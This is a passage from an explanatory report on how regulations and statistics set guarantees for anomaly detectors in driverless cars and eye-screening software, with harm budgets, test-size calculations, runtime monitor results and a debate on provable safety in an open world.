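The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers test the known hazards directly and search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances in varied conditions. If 3,000 hours of driving reveal no new hazard, engineers can be 95% confident that new hazards appear less than once per 1,000 hours, provided that later driving resembles the test routes. An anomaly detector can make a scenario less dangerous even while it remains unknown to the engineers, as long as the detector flags it and the fallback is safe. ISO 21448 leaves the developer to choose and justify the acceptance criteria.

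ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar reasoning to AI components in road vehicles, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists topics that a safety case must address and expects companies to track whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, but it sets no pass mark.

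### The European rules for driverless vehicles

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, adds requirements for valet parking but keeps the original performance requirements as a basis for approval.

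Under these requirements, the vehicle must recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD), including those on rain, fog, light, lane markings and road type. It must detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate leaving the domain. At the boundary, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a stable stop.

The listed conditions do not include unfamiliarity, so a mattress on a dry road at noon does not trigger the duty to stop at the boundary. Other clauses cover the mattress, because they require the vehicle to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, such as lost cargo, road works and police officers. The regulation does not specify how. A car may comply by recognising the mattress, flagging it as an anomaly or measuring with lidar that something solid is in the way. For critical situations, however, the duty covers only those that are "reasonably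 foreseeable", so it is least useful for objects that nobody foresaw.

The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. But the regulation gives a figure for the fallback, the minimal risk manoeuvre, during which the vehicle should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. At that rate, stopping from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. If the detector needs one second to flag an anomaly, the vehicle travels another 28 metres before it starts to brake.

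The regulation also requires vehicles to record every minimal risk manoeuvre and every request to a remote operator, with the time, the position and, where appropriate, the reason. San Francisco never received the location of each stalled Waymo after the power cut. A European authority could reconstruct much of that information from these records, although access depends on EU and national law.

### The United Nations rules

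In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, UN Regulation 185 for countries that recognise each other's type approvals and Global Technical Regulation 26 for parties to a separate agreement, which include the United States.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other text has no direct effect on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law, but may decline if it gives its reason in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and its comment period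 runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

The main duties are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, quotes requirements that the system not cause a collision and that it detect and respond to relevant objects and events. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the system must have safe fallback strategies. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that lets manufacturers choose how to apply this benchmark and does not presume that any approach is better than another.

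Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that this was deliberate. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

Manufacturers must still provide some numbers on test coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a clause requiring the safety case to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to judge whether testing covers the operational design domain and its boundaries. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in stressing this clause.

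High test coverage is weak evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar objects. Suppose a company divides its domain into four kinds of weather, three light levels, five types of road and ten objects, which makes 600 combinations. If it tests them all, its coverage is 100%, even if the ten objects don't include a mattress. Coverage measures how much of its list the company has tested, and the list may be incomplete.

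The duty to reach a safe stop also has gaps. *ADS* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, points out that the text does not require a report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other road users during the manoeuvre. A car that stops across the exit of a fire station might therefore not be counted as a failed stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the United Kingdom suggested that the next phase of work might add requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. The lack of expected remote support was the problem in San Francisco. Guidance on applying the current rules could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

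Separate UN rules for driver assistance, also published on EUR-Lex, accept that a system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, because the driver remains in control and has to notice what the system misses.

### How a detector enters the safety case

The UN rules center on the safety case but leave most of its technical content to the manufacturer. The York review by Hodge and colleagues explains what an anomaly detector can contribute at each stage of development.

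At the design stage, engineers work out how each component could contribute to a hazard and derive the component's requirements from that. They should also decide then how the vehicle will respond when the detector flags an input. A handover to a remote operator, for example, needs communication links, alerts and staff, so a detector added to a finished vehicle may have no useful response to trigger.

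Engineers also have to choose between a detector inside the main model, which Hodge and colleagues call a filter, and a separate one, which they call a wrapper. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends on the model's. If the model's features represent a mattress as road, a filter that uses the same features will probably miss it too. A wrapper can provide a more independent check.

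Detectors can also help check the training data. A safety case has to argue that these data cover the domain and contain no anomalies mislabelled as normal. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 20 detection methods performed clearly worse when the training labels were unreliable. Many could not distinguish anomalous images from normal images that the classifier got wrong. Hospital archives are vulnerable to labelling errors, as the mislabelled radiographs showed.

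People independent of the developers should carry out the testing. During testing, a detector can reveal parts of the domain where the model performs below its requirement. The company can then collect more data or narrow the domain, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off fast roads during floods. The accuracy and frequency of detection can also be criteria for releasing the software.

In operation, the detector has to handle both single odd inputs and gradual changes. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse with the growth of plants around a farm robot. The lighting failure calls for an immediate response, while the plant growth may require the company to retrain the model and the detector and to revise the safety case, which was based on the earlier conditions.

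They also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, because a system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%. Most research measures how anomalies affect one component and not how the error spreads through the vehicle. The simulator studies without a closed loop have the same weakness.

Few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer give the worst case. SAFe, for example, is too slow for a moving car, regardless of its scores. For detectors built on large general-purpose models, the training data may have included the supposed test anomalies, so a good result does not show that the detector would recognise something new.

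### Diagnostic software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device against its intended use, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes. Numerical targets vary by device. The trial of IDx-DR, for example, had to show a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. These targets cover only the disease the device looks for, not how it handles a different disease in the same photograph.

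The FDA's main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers the whole life of a device but was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, plans to issue a final version. She said that developers must train and validate their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients. Such data reduce the number of unfamiliar cases, but a representative test can still hide failures on rare ones. If a disease affects one patient in 2,000 and the program misreads every case, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

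The draft also covers monitoring after release. This monitoring can reveal a new scanner or a change in the patient population, but it does not replace a detector that checks individual scans.

Guidance on planned changes is further along. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to the FDA, describing the modifications it plans to make and how it will test them. Healthcare IT News' *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* quotes the FDA as confirming that changes made under an authorised plan need no new marketing submission. Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance to 18 August 2025 and an earlier version to December 2024.

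Such a plan could suit conformal detectors well, because they need recalibration when normal images change. The manufacturer could specify in advance a fixed rule for updating the threshold, such as having each hospital collect 999 normal images after a scanner replacement and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The FDA would still have to accept the plan, and the hospital would need a safe procedure for patients who arrive before recalibration is complete.

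### Diagnostic software in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most diagnostic software needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. The manufacturer must show through a clinical evaluation that the device performs as intended, manage its risks and monitor it after sale. A parallel regulation covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. Neither regulation sets a general detection rate for unfamiliar images.

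The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the instructions for use must state the accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Where appropriate, the system also needs protection against adversarial examples.

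The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers need to check the current consolidated text. These provisions mostly don't cover vehicles, which the Act leaves to type-approval law.

### What separates the two sectors

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Duty most relevant to unfamiliar inputs | Numbers for detection |
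|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Find and reduce unknown hazards, and justify the remaining risk | Developer chooses |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Recognise the domain's limits and stop safely | Manufacturer chooses |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Respond to relevant objects and have a safe fallback | Manufacturer chooses, authority reviews |
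| FDA lifecycle guidance | Draft as of July 2026 | Validate on the intended patients and monitor after release | Set for each device |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final, non-binding | Test modifications according to an authorised plan | Set in each plan |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Perform as intended and monitor after sale | Set for each device |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable to devices | Be resilient to errors and inconsistencies | Manufacturer declares accuracy |

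Vehicle rules focus on the operational design domain (ODD) and the fallback because a driverless car has to respond within seconds. Medical device rules focus on intended use, clinical performance and monitoring after sale. They leave more of the fallback to local procedure, such as the referral rules in the Thai eye clinics, because a clinic usually has time to ask a specialist.

Each sector could borrow from the other. The European vehicle rules require the vehicle itself to detect when it has left its permitted conditions. The medical device rules contain no general requirement as explicit as this, so a program that reads chest X-rays may depend on staff not to send it a knee X-ray. However, device makers have to measure performance on real patients. Vehicle makers could likewise report how often their cars encounter closed lanes or lost cargo and how often the cars respond correctly.

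### Certificates and approvals in practice

The word "certificate" causes confusion because EU authorities also issue a "type-approval certificate", which records an administrative decision that a vehicle type meets the rules. The authority weighs many kinds of evidence about the whole vehicle, and its decision stands until changed or withdrawn. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation's advocacy director warns against treating the UN rules as a "definitive validation" of the technology.

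A mathematical certificate covers one property of one detector and holds only while its assumptions do. If a new scanner breaks those assumptions, a conformal guarantee can lapse while the device remains authorised. Regulators can also restrict a system while its certificate still holds. California barred Waymo from freeways, and a valid bound on false alarms would not have prevented this.

A manufacturer could still use a certificate in the EU application form for vehicles, which has headings for acceptance criteria and the uncertainty of the results. For example, the manufacturer could report a miss rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, based on 59 independent recordings of lost cargo. The assessor could then check whether the recordings were independent and representative of the roads where the cars will drive. A worst-case certificate could help show compliance with the AI Act's provision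 on adversarial examples, but current ones, such as ProoD's, are weak evidence at a practical threshold.

A vehicle's approval and its detector's certificate are most likely to diverge when the software is updated. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, partly to avoid new approvals for each model update. This would let companies fix errors faster. But unless the internal process required recalibrating the detector before each release, the approval would continue after the certificate had lapsed.

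## Deriving the detector's guarantee from acceptable harm

Most of these rules leave the numbers to the manufacturer, who must then decide how many anomalies a detector may miss. That limit can be derived from the harm that people would accept, but not from a benchmark score. Unless a source is named, the figures in the following budgets are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real manufacturer or clinic would have to measure its own.

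### A harm budget for driving

Suppose that once every 10,000 km, a car meets an anomaly its planner cannot handle, such as a mattress that the camera network classifies as road. If the detector misses such an anomaly, harm results 1% of the time, because the car usually passes beside the object or hits it without injuring anyone. The target is at most one harm per 100 million km.

Over that distance the car meets 10,000 such anomalies. If the detector missed them all, 100 would cause harm, so it may miss 1% of them. In general,

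$$H = r\,m\,h, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \le \frac{H}{r\,h},$$

where $H$ is the acceptable number of harms per kilometre, $r$ the number of anomalies per kilometre, $m$ the miss rate and $h$ the share of misses that cause harm.

The allowable miss rate depends heavily on the acceptable risk. Dietterich's talk *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025) gives the example of a lorry on a freeway, with an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours. At 80 km/h, that is one death per 8 billion km. If 1% of misses were fatal and the lorry met anomalies as often as the car, its detector could miss only 0.0125% of them.

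Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the conditions that hide an object may also make hitting it more dangerous. Suppose 90% of anomalies occur in good weather, where the detector misses 0.5% and a miss would cause harm 0.5% of the time. The other 10% occur in heavy rain, where both figures are 5.5%. Both still average 1% over all anomalies, so multiplying them gives one harm per 100 million km, but the car actually causes 3.25. For this reason, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models perception errors and road hazards together to estimate accident rates. A simpler remedy is to set a separate budget for rain. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes criteria of this kind, which limit how often a vehicle may behave hazardously in a given type of scenario.

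The budget also needs a definition of harm. In ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, harm means injury to people, so a dented bumper would not count. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard and several other terms depend on it. A manufacturer has to supply such missing definitions before its numbers are meaningful.

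### From a crash rate to missed objects

Safety cases often lack the step that connects crashes to detection errors. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites a template in which one sample claim is a limit on crashes per million miles and another is that a network recognises traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not show how the recognition rate affects the crash rate.

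Their own template begins with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It divides this limit among hazardous situations, such as waiting to turn left as another car approaches. For each situation, engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would make the car turn too early. They then restate the limit in terms of how often the situation arises, how often those errors occur in it, and how often a crash follows. Every step down to individual frames is a mathematical deduction, and tests supply evidence only for the lowest-level figures.

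Under this approach, the miss rate in the detector's guarantee should refer to whole encounters with an object rather than single frames. Missing the mattress in one frame out of ten does no harm, but missing it in every frame until the car can no longer stop may be fatal. Errors far from the car's path may not matter.

Salay and colleagues' deduction assumes that the other components work as designed and that the engineers have covered every hazardous pattern of errors. The engineers cannot list every object, but they can describe a pattern by position and size. For example, "fails to report something more than 20 cm high in the lane within 100 m" covers a mattress even if nobody thought of mattresses.

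### Reaction time and needless stops

A flag that comes too late to prevent a collision counts as a miss. If the detector eventually flags 99.5% of anomalies but 2% of those flags are late, the effective miss rate is about 2.5%.

How late is too late depends on the speed. A car travelling at speed $v$ that takes time $t$ to flag an object and start braking, then slows at a constant rate $a$, needs a distance of

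$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose the sensors can show the mattress from 110 m away and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the target limit in the European rules for a minimal risk manoeuvre. With a total delay of half a second, the car can stop in time from just under 100 km/h. The highest safe speed falls to 93 km/h with a delay of one second and to 82 km/h with a delay of two. The car could brake harder, but a following driver would then have less time to react.

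Needless stops also use part of the budget. If the car makes a needless stop every 1,000 km and one such stop in a million injures somebody, needless stops cause 0.1 harms per 100 million km. The fallback may also cause harm after a correct flag. If it does so once in 100,000 responses, the roughly 10,000 correct flags add another 0.1. Together, these leave 0.8 harms for misses and lower the permitted miss rate from 1% to 0.8%. If one needless stop in 100,000 caused an injury, needless stops alone would use the whole budget, and no detector with that false-alarm rate would be good enough.

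One needless stop per 1,000 km is already a demanding limit. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the detector scores 720,000 frames over that distance. If a single flagged frame could stop the car, a conformal guarantee of at most one false alarm per 720,000 frames on average would need at least 719,999 normal calibration examples. Requiring several flagged frames before braking would reduce needless stops but add delay.

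### A harm budget for screening

A hypothetical program screens 100,000 people a year for nine eye diseases. Five hundred of their photographs fall outside the model's scope, for example because they show a tenth disease. If the detector misses one of these, the program gives an ordinary but unreliable result, and 5% of such results delay a diagnosis long enough to cause serious harm. Missing all 500 would seriously harm 25 people. If the health service accepts serious harm to five people a year, the detector may miss up to 20% of the 500 photographs, or 100.

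With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the detector also flags 2,985 of the 99,500 ordinary photographs. Adding the 400 anomalies it catches gives 3,385 referrals a year, or 13 to 14 per working day. If the specialists can see only 12 a day, 385 people are still waiting at the end of the year, and a newly referred patient then waits more than six weeks. Some of those people have the diseases the detector was supposed to catch, so the queue causes the kind of delay the budget limits.

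Lowering the miss rate makes the queue longer. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, halving the miss rate to 10% raises the false-alarm rate to about 7.5%. The clinic avoids 50 unreliable results but makes almost 4,500 more needless referrals, or about 90 for each result avoided. This is probably worthwhile if a referral only requires a specialist to look at the photograph for two minutes, but probably not if each patient loses a day's work.

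### What a test can establish

A company could test the driving target directly, but it would have to drive 300 million km without causing harm to show with 95% confidence that it causes harm less than once per 100 million km. Testing the detector separately is much faster. If the detector's true miss rate were 1%, it would catch $n$ independent anomalies in a row with probability $0.99^n$. This probability first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so catching 299 anomalies without a miss supports a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

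A detector's true miss rate must be well below 1% for it to pass reliably. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 anomalies. A 90% chance requires a miss rate of about 0.035%. The company can instead choose in advance a larger test that allows some misses, such as 473 anomalies with at most one miss or 628 with at most two.

Screening has a looser limit, so its test allows many more misses. With 300 independent anomalous photographs, the detector could miss up to 48 and the result would still support a claim that its miss rate is below 20%.

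The anomalies have to be independent. A video of one mattress may contain 299 frames, but it counts as a single encounter. The result also applies only to anomalies from the same source as the test cases. Suppose the company uses 100 mattresses, 100 ladders and 99 deer, and the detector catches them all. The 1% limit then holds for that mixture, but the deer results alone support a limit of only 3%. The test gives no limit for anomalies it did not include, such as kangaroos.

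The other figures in the budget need evidence too. If three of them each hold with 95% confidence, the probability that all three hold may be as low as 85%. To keep 95% overall, each must hold with about 98.3% confidence, which raises the number of anomalies required from 299 to 408. The share of misses that cause harm is especially hard to measure, because the company can't let cars hit hundreds of objects. It would have to use simulations and crash records, and show that they match what happens on the road.

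### Unfamiliar inputs or likely errors

In the screening budget, the detector is meant to catch photographs outside the model's scope. Researchers disagree about whether these should be photographs unlike the training data or photographs the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue for the second definition in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer, and want a monitor to reject everything else.

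One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly when an input becomes unfamiliar. When they brightened test photographs by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. It is unclear whether such photographs are still normal, but anyone with the labels can check whether the network classified them correctly.

They also asked how well a perfect novelty detector would catch errors. They simulated one with the true labels, which show whether each image came from the normal test set or an anomalous one. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of errors, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. With altered images, such as blurred ones, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

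The 93% overstates the usefulness of novelty detection because new classes caused many of the errors in those tests. If the program in the screening example misreads all 500 anomalous photographs and 2% of the 99,500 ordinary ones, it makes 2,490 errors. A perfect novelty detector would catch 500 of them, or 20%.

*ImageNet-OOD* partly answers this objection. It accepts that recent detectors do not beat softmax confidence at finding errors, but points out that systems which keep learning after release still need to recognise new classes. Its experiments show why the two goals can conflict. Max-Logit, a score equal to the classifier's highest raw output, was slightly better than softmax confidence at separating new classes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.805 against 0.798. It was worse at finding errors of any kind, with 0.841 against 0.869. Max-Logit gained its lead on new classes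 by rating misclassified familiar images as more normal, not by recognising new classes better. A clinic wants those misclassified images rated as less normal.

Low confidence is not a reliable sign of novelty either. Li and colleagues, who ran the oracle experiment, compared familiar photographs that show several objects with photographs of new classes. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

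Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested accepting an answer only if it passed both a novelty score and an error score. This clearly beat using a single score when the anomalies were far from the normal data but helped little when they were close to it. They also chose the best pair of thresholds on the test data, which a clinic could not do for diseases it has never seen.

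Guérin has since helped to test a combination of monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a network that finds the runway in images of an aircraft's landing approach. One monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the permitted range. Another compares simple image properties, such as brightness, with those of the training images, and a third checks for unusual features inside the network. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

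| Monitor | Share of all images rejected | Share of the network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors by rejecting 40.8% of the images, but rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. The check for unfamiliar image properties did hardly better than chance, while the monitor of internal features did about twice as well as chance.

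The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images, as a faulty camera might. The network was wrong on 81.6% of them. The monitor of internal features caught only 6% of the errors, while the check on image properties rejected every image, which is reasonable when the camera is broken.

A harm budget should target errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, because a correct answer on an unfamiliar photograph harms nobody. But an error monitor can be calibrated only on inputs whose correct answers are known, so its guarantee does not cover a new disease or a broken camera. A novelty detector is a backup for those cases, and the budget should allow for its false alarms separately. For a car, even errors are only a rough guide to harm, since misclassifying a parked lorry as a bus rarely matters.

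### Whether anyone can prove safety in an open world

The figures in these budgets describe only anomalies that somebody has already counted. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, argues that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, where new kinds of objects keep appearing. To act cautiously at the right moments, the system would have to detect exactly when a situation falls outside its knowledge, which he considers impossible.

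His argument rests on the fact that training may not produce the features that distinguish a new object, which is also why a network trained on cats failed to recognise dogs as new. In an experiment that Dietterich describes, a network learned six classes of small photographs and then received images from four others. Most of the new images ended up near the centre of its feature space, away from the known classes, but many fell among them. Training on far more varied data helps, he says, because the network may then have suitable features even for an object it has never seen, such as a one-wheeled electric board. But nobody can guarantee that it will have suitable features for every future object.

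Better estimates of a model's uncertainty do not remove the problem. One approach trains several networks, or considers many possible settings of one network, and treats their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues point out that this disagreement shrinks as the normal training data grow, because there is less doubt about the right settings, even though new objects do not become rarer. In their experiment, detection got worse with more data.

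*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay to which Dietterich responded, defends a narrower claim. It accepts that any proof about the physical world depends on a model of that world, and proposes a proof in three layers. The bottom layer is software that engineers have already proved free of certain faults. The middle layer uses measured failure rates and redundant sensors to limit how often the car receives wrong information. The top layer is simple, verified code that blocks any action by the AI driver that breaks formal driving rules. The car will not cause a crash if its sensors are right and other road users obey the law, but someone else may still crash into it.

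This proposal is weakest in its middle layer. The essay treats sensor reliability as a largely solved engineering problem, which is reasonable for a camera that stops working but less reasonable when the camera works and the network behind it classifies a mattress as road. The verified code would then let the car drive on, since the rules permit driving on a clear road.

Adding a second sensor helps, but perhaps less than expected. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss 10% of objects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object 1% of the time. But if 3% of objects are so low and dark that both systems always miss them, and the other misses are independent, both miss the same object 3.5% of the time. The company should therefore test the two systems together on the same 299 objects.

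Restricting the domain can achieve more than improving the detector. If the car stays on slower roads and only 0.2% of misses cause harm there, the basic budget allows a miss rate of 5% instead of 1%. The company then needs the detector to catch 59 anomalies without a miss instead of 299.

A company can even set a limit on the risk from objects that the detector will never recognise. Suppose it assumes that the detector misses every object of an unlisted kind, and allows these misses to cause 0.3 harms per 100 million km. If 1% of them cause harm, the car can meet at most one such object every 3.3 million km on average. Driving 10 million km without meeting one would support that limit with 95% confidence. A fleet of Waymo's size covers this distance in about 11 days.

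The company cannot easily know that no such object appeared, since the detector by assumption would not have flagged it. The company would have to look for other traces, such as an unexplained jolt, lidar points above the road surface or other drivers swerving. Some traces are easy to misread. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of the car's way, and the car records no problem because it kept the required 2 metres, although it would have come too close if the pedestrian had stood still.

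Dietterich is right that an unconditional proof is impossible, and the theorems about learning from normal data alone support this. Conditional guarantees can still be useful, which he does not dispute. The Future of Life Institute describes earlier work in which his team tried to set alarm thresholds that guarantee detection of a chosen fraction of anomalies. He has also suggested stating the assumptions behind any claim of provable safety and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce them.

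The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The essay concentrates on what engineers can prove before release, while Dietterich treats safety as something an organisation has to maintain. New objects threaten it, and so do budget cuts and staff losses. He therefore wants companies to count anomalies and near misses, find their causes, and stay ready to redesign the system. A conditional guarantee needs this work too, because somebody has to notice when a condition fails.

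### A specification for the car

With the reserve for unlisted objects, the car's budget is as follows:

| Source of harm | Assumption | Harms per 100 million km |
|---|---|---|
| Listed anomalies, missed or flagged late | 10,000 encounters, 0.5% missed, 1% of misses harmful | 0.5 |
| Unlisted anomalies, all missed | One per 3.3 million km, 1% harmful | 0.3 |
| Failed fallback after a correct flag | About 10,000 flags, 1 in 100,000 harmful | 0.1 |
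| Needless stops | 100,000 stops, 1 in a million harmful | 0.1 |

The permitted miss rate has now fallen to 0.5%, which takes 598 independent encounters without a miss to support. The guarantee could read:

| Clause | Requirement | Can existing methods meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | The detector misses or flags late at most 0.5% of encounters, with 95% confidence, and causes at most one needless stop per 1,000 km | The statistics exist, but no detector described here has shown this performance |
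| Anomalies covered | Lost cargo, animals and debris over 20 cm high in the car's lane, in the listed regions and weather | Yes, if the company collects enough separate encounters of each kind |
| Assumptions checked in operation | Sensor health, weather, rate of flags, and traces of missed objects | Partly: faults and large changes are detectable, but rare new objects may leave no trace |
| Reaction time | Braking starts within one second of the object coming into range at 110 m, at speeds up to 93 km/h | Some detectors are fast enough, but the worst-case delay needs testing |
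| Fallback capacity | The car can stop safely without remote help, and enough agents are on duty for a city-wide power cut | Yes, by engineering and staffing, not by a certificate |
| Conditions that void the guarantee | New software or sensors, a new region, or an unlisted anomaly more often than every 3.3 million km | Yes for the first three; the last depends on finding the missed objects |

The most important clauses remain unmet, since none of the road benchmarks measures whole encounters at a fixed threshold with a deadline. A worst-case certificate would not replace such a test, because it covers only tiny changes to a known image. Until a detector passes such a test, the company can stay within its harm limit only by lowering the other factors, for instance by using slower roads or adding a second sensor.

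### A specification for the eye clinic

The clinic's limits are looser and a specialist can correct many of the detector's mistakes, so existing methods come closer to meeting the clinic's specification.

| Clause | Requirement | Can existing methods meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | At most 20% of covered anomalies missed and at most 3% of normal photographs flagged, each with 95% confidence | False alarms: yes. Misses: testable, but not yet shown together with so few false alarms |
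| Anomalies covered | Unreadable photographs, images of anything but a retina, and a named list of other eye diseases | Yes for the named diseases, no for a disease without test images |
| Assumptions checked in operation | Camera model, patients' ages, weekly rate of flags, and a specialist's review of a random sample of accepted photographs | Mostly: a rare new disease may go unnoticed for months |
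| Reaction time | The flag appears before the patient leaves, and a specialist reviews the photograph within five working days | Yes |
| Fallback capacity | Specialists can review 20 flagged photographs a day, against an average of 14 | Yes, unless one cause affects many clinics at once |
| Conditions that void the guarantee | A new camera, new software, a different group of patients, or a flag rate well above its usual level | Yes, if the clinic has a plan for the period until recalibration |

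To meet the false-alarm limit, a clinic can collect 999 normal photographs with its own camera and flag any new photograph that scores above the 21st-highest of them. The true false-alarm rate then averages 2.1% across such calibration sets and is below 3% for more than 95% of them.

The limit on misses is harder to meet. The retinal detector trained on nine conditions caught about as many photographs of other diseases as the clinic needs. But even on its own test set, its false-alarm rate was almost 10%, which would give the programme nearly 10,000 needless referrals a year instead of 2,985.

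Replacing a camera voids the guarantee until the detector is recalibrated, which requires 999 new photographs. If the programme's 400 daily patients are spread evenly over 20 clinics, each clinic needs about 50 working days to collect them. Sending all of a clinic's photographs to the specialists during that period would add 20 a day to their usual 14, far above their capacity of 20. Until the new threshold is ready, the clinic could instead photograph each patient with both cameras and use only the old camera's images for diagnosis.
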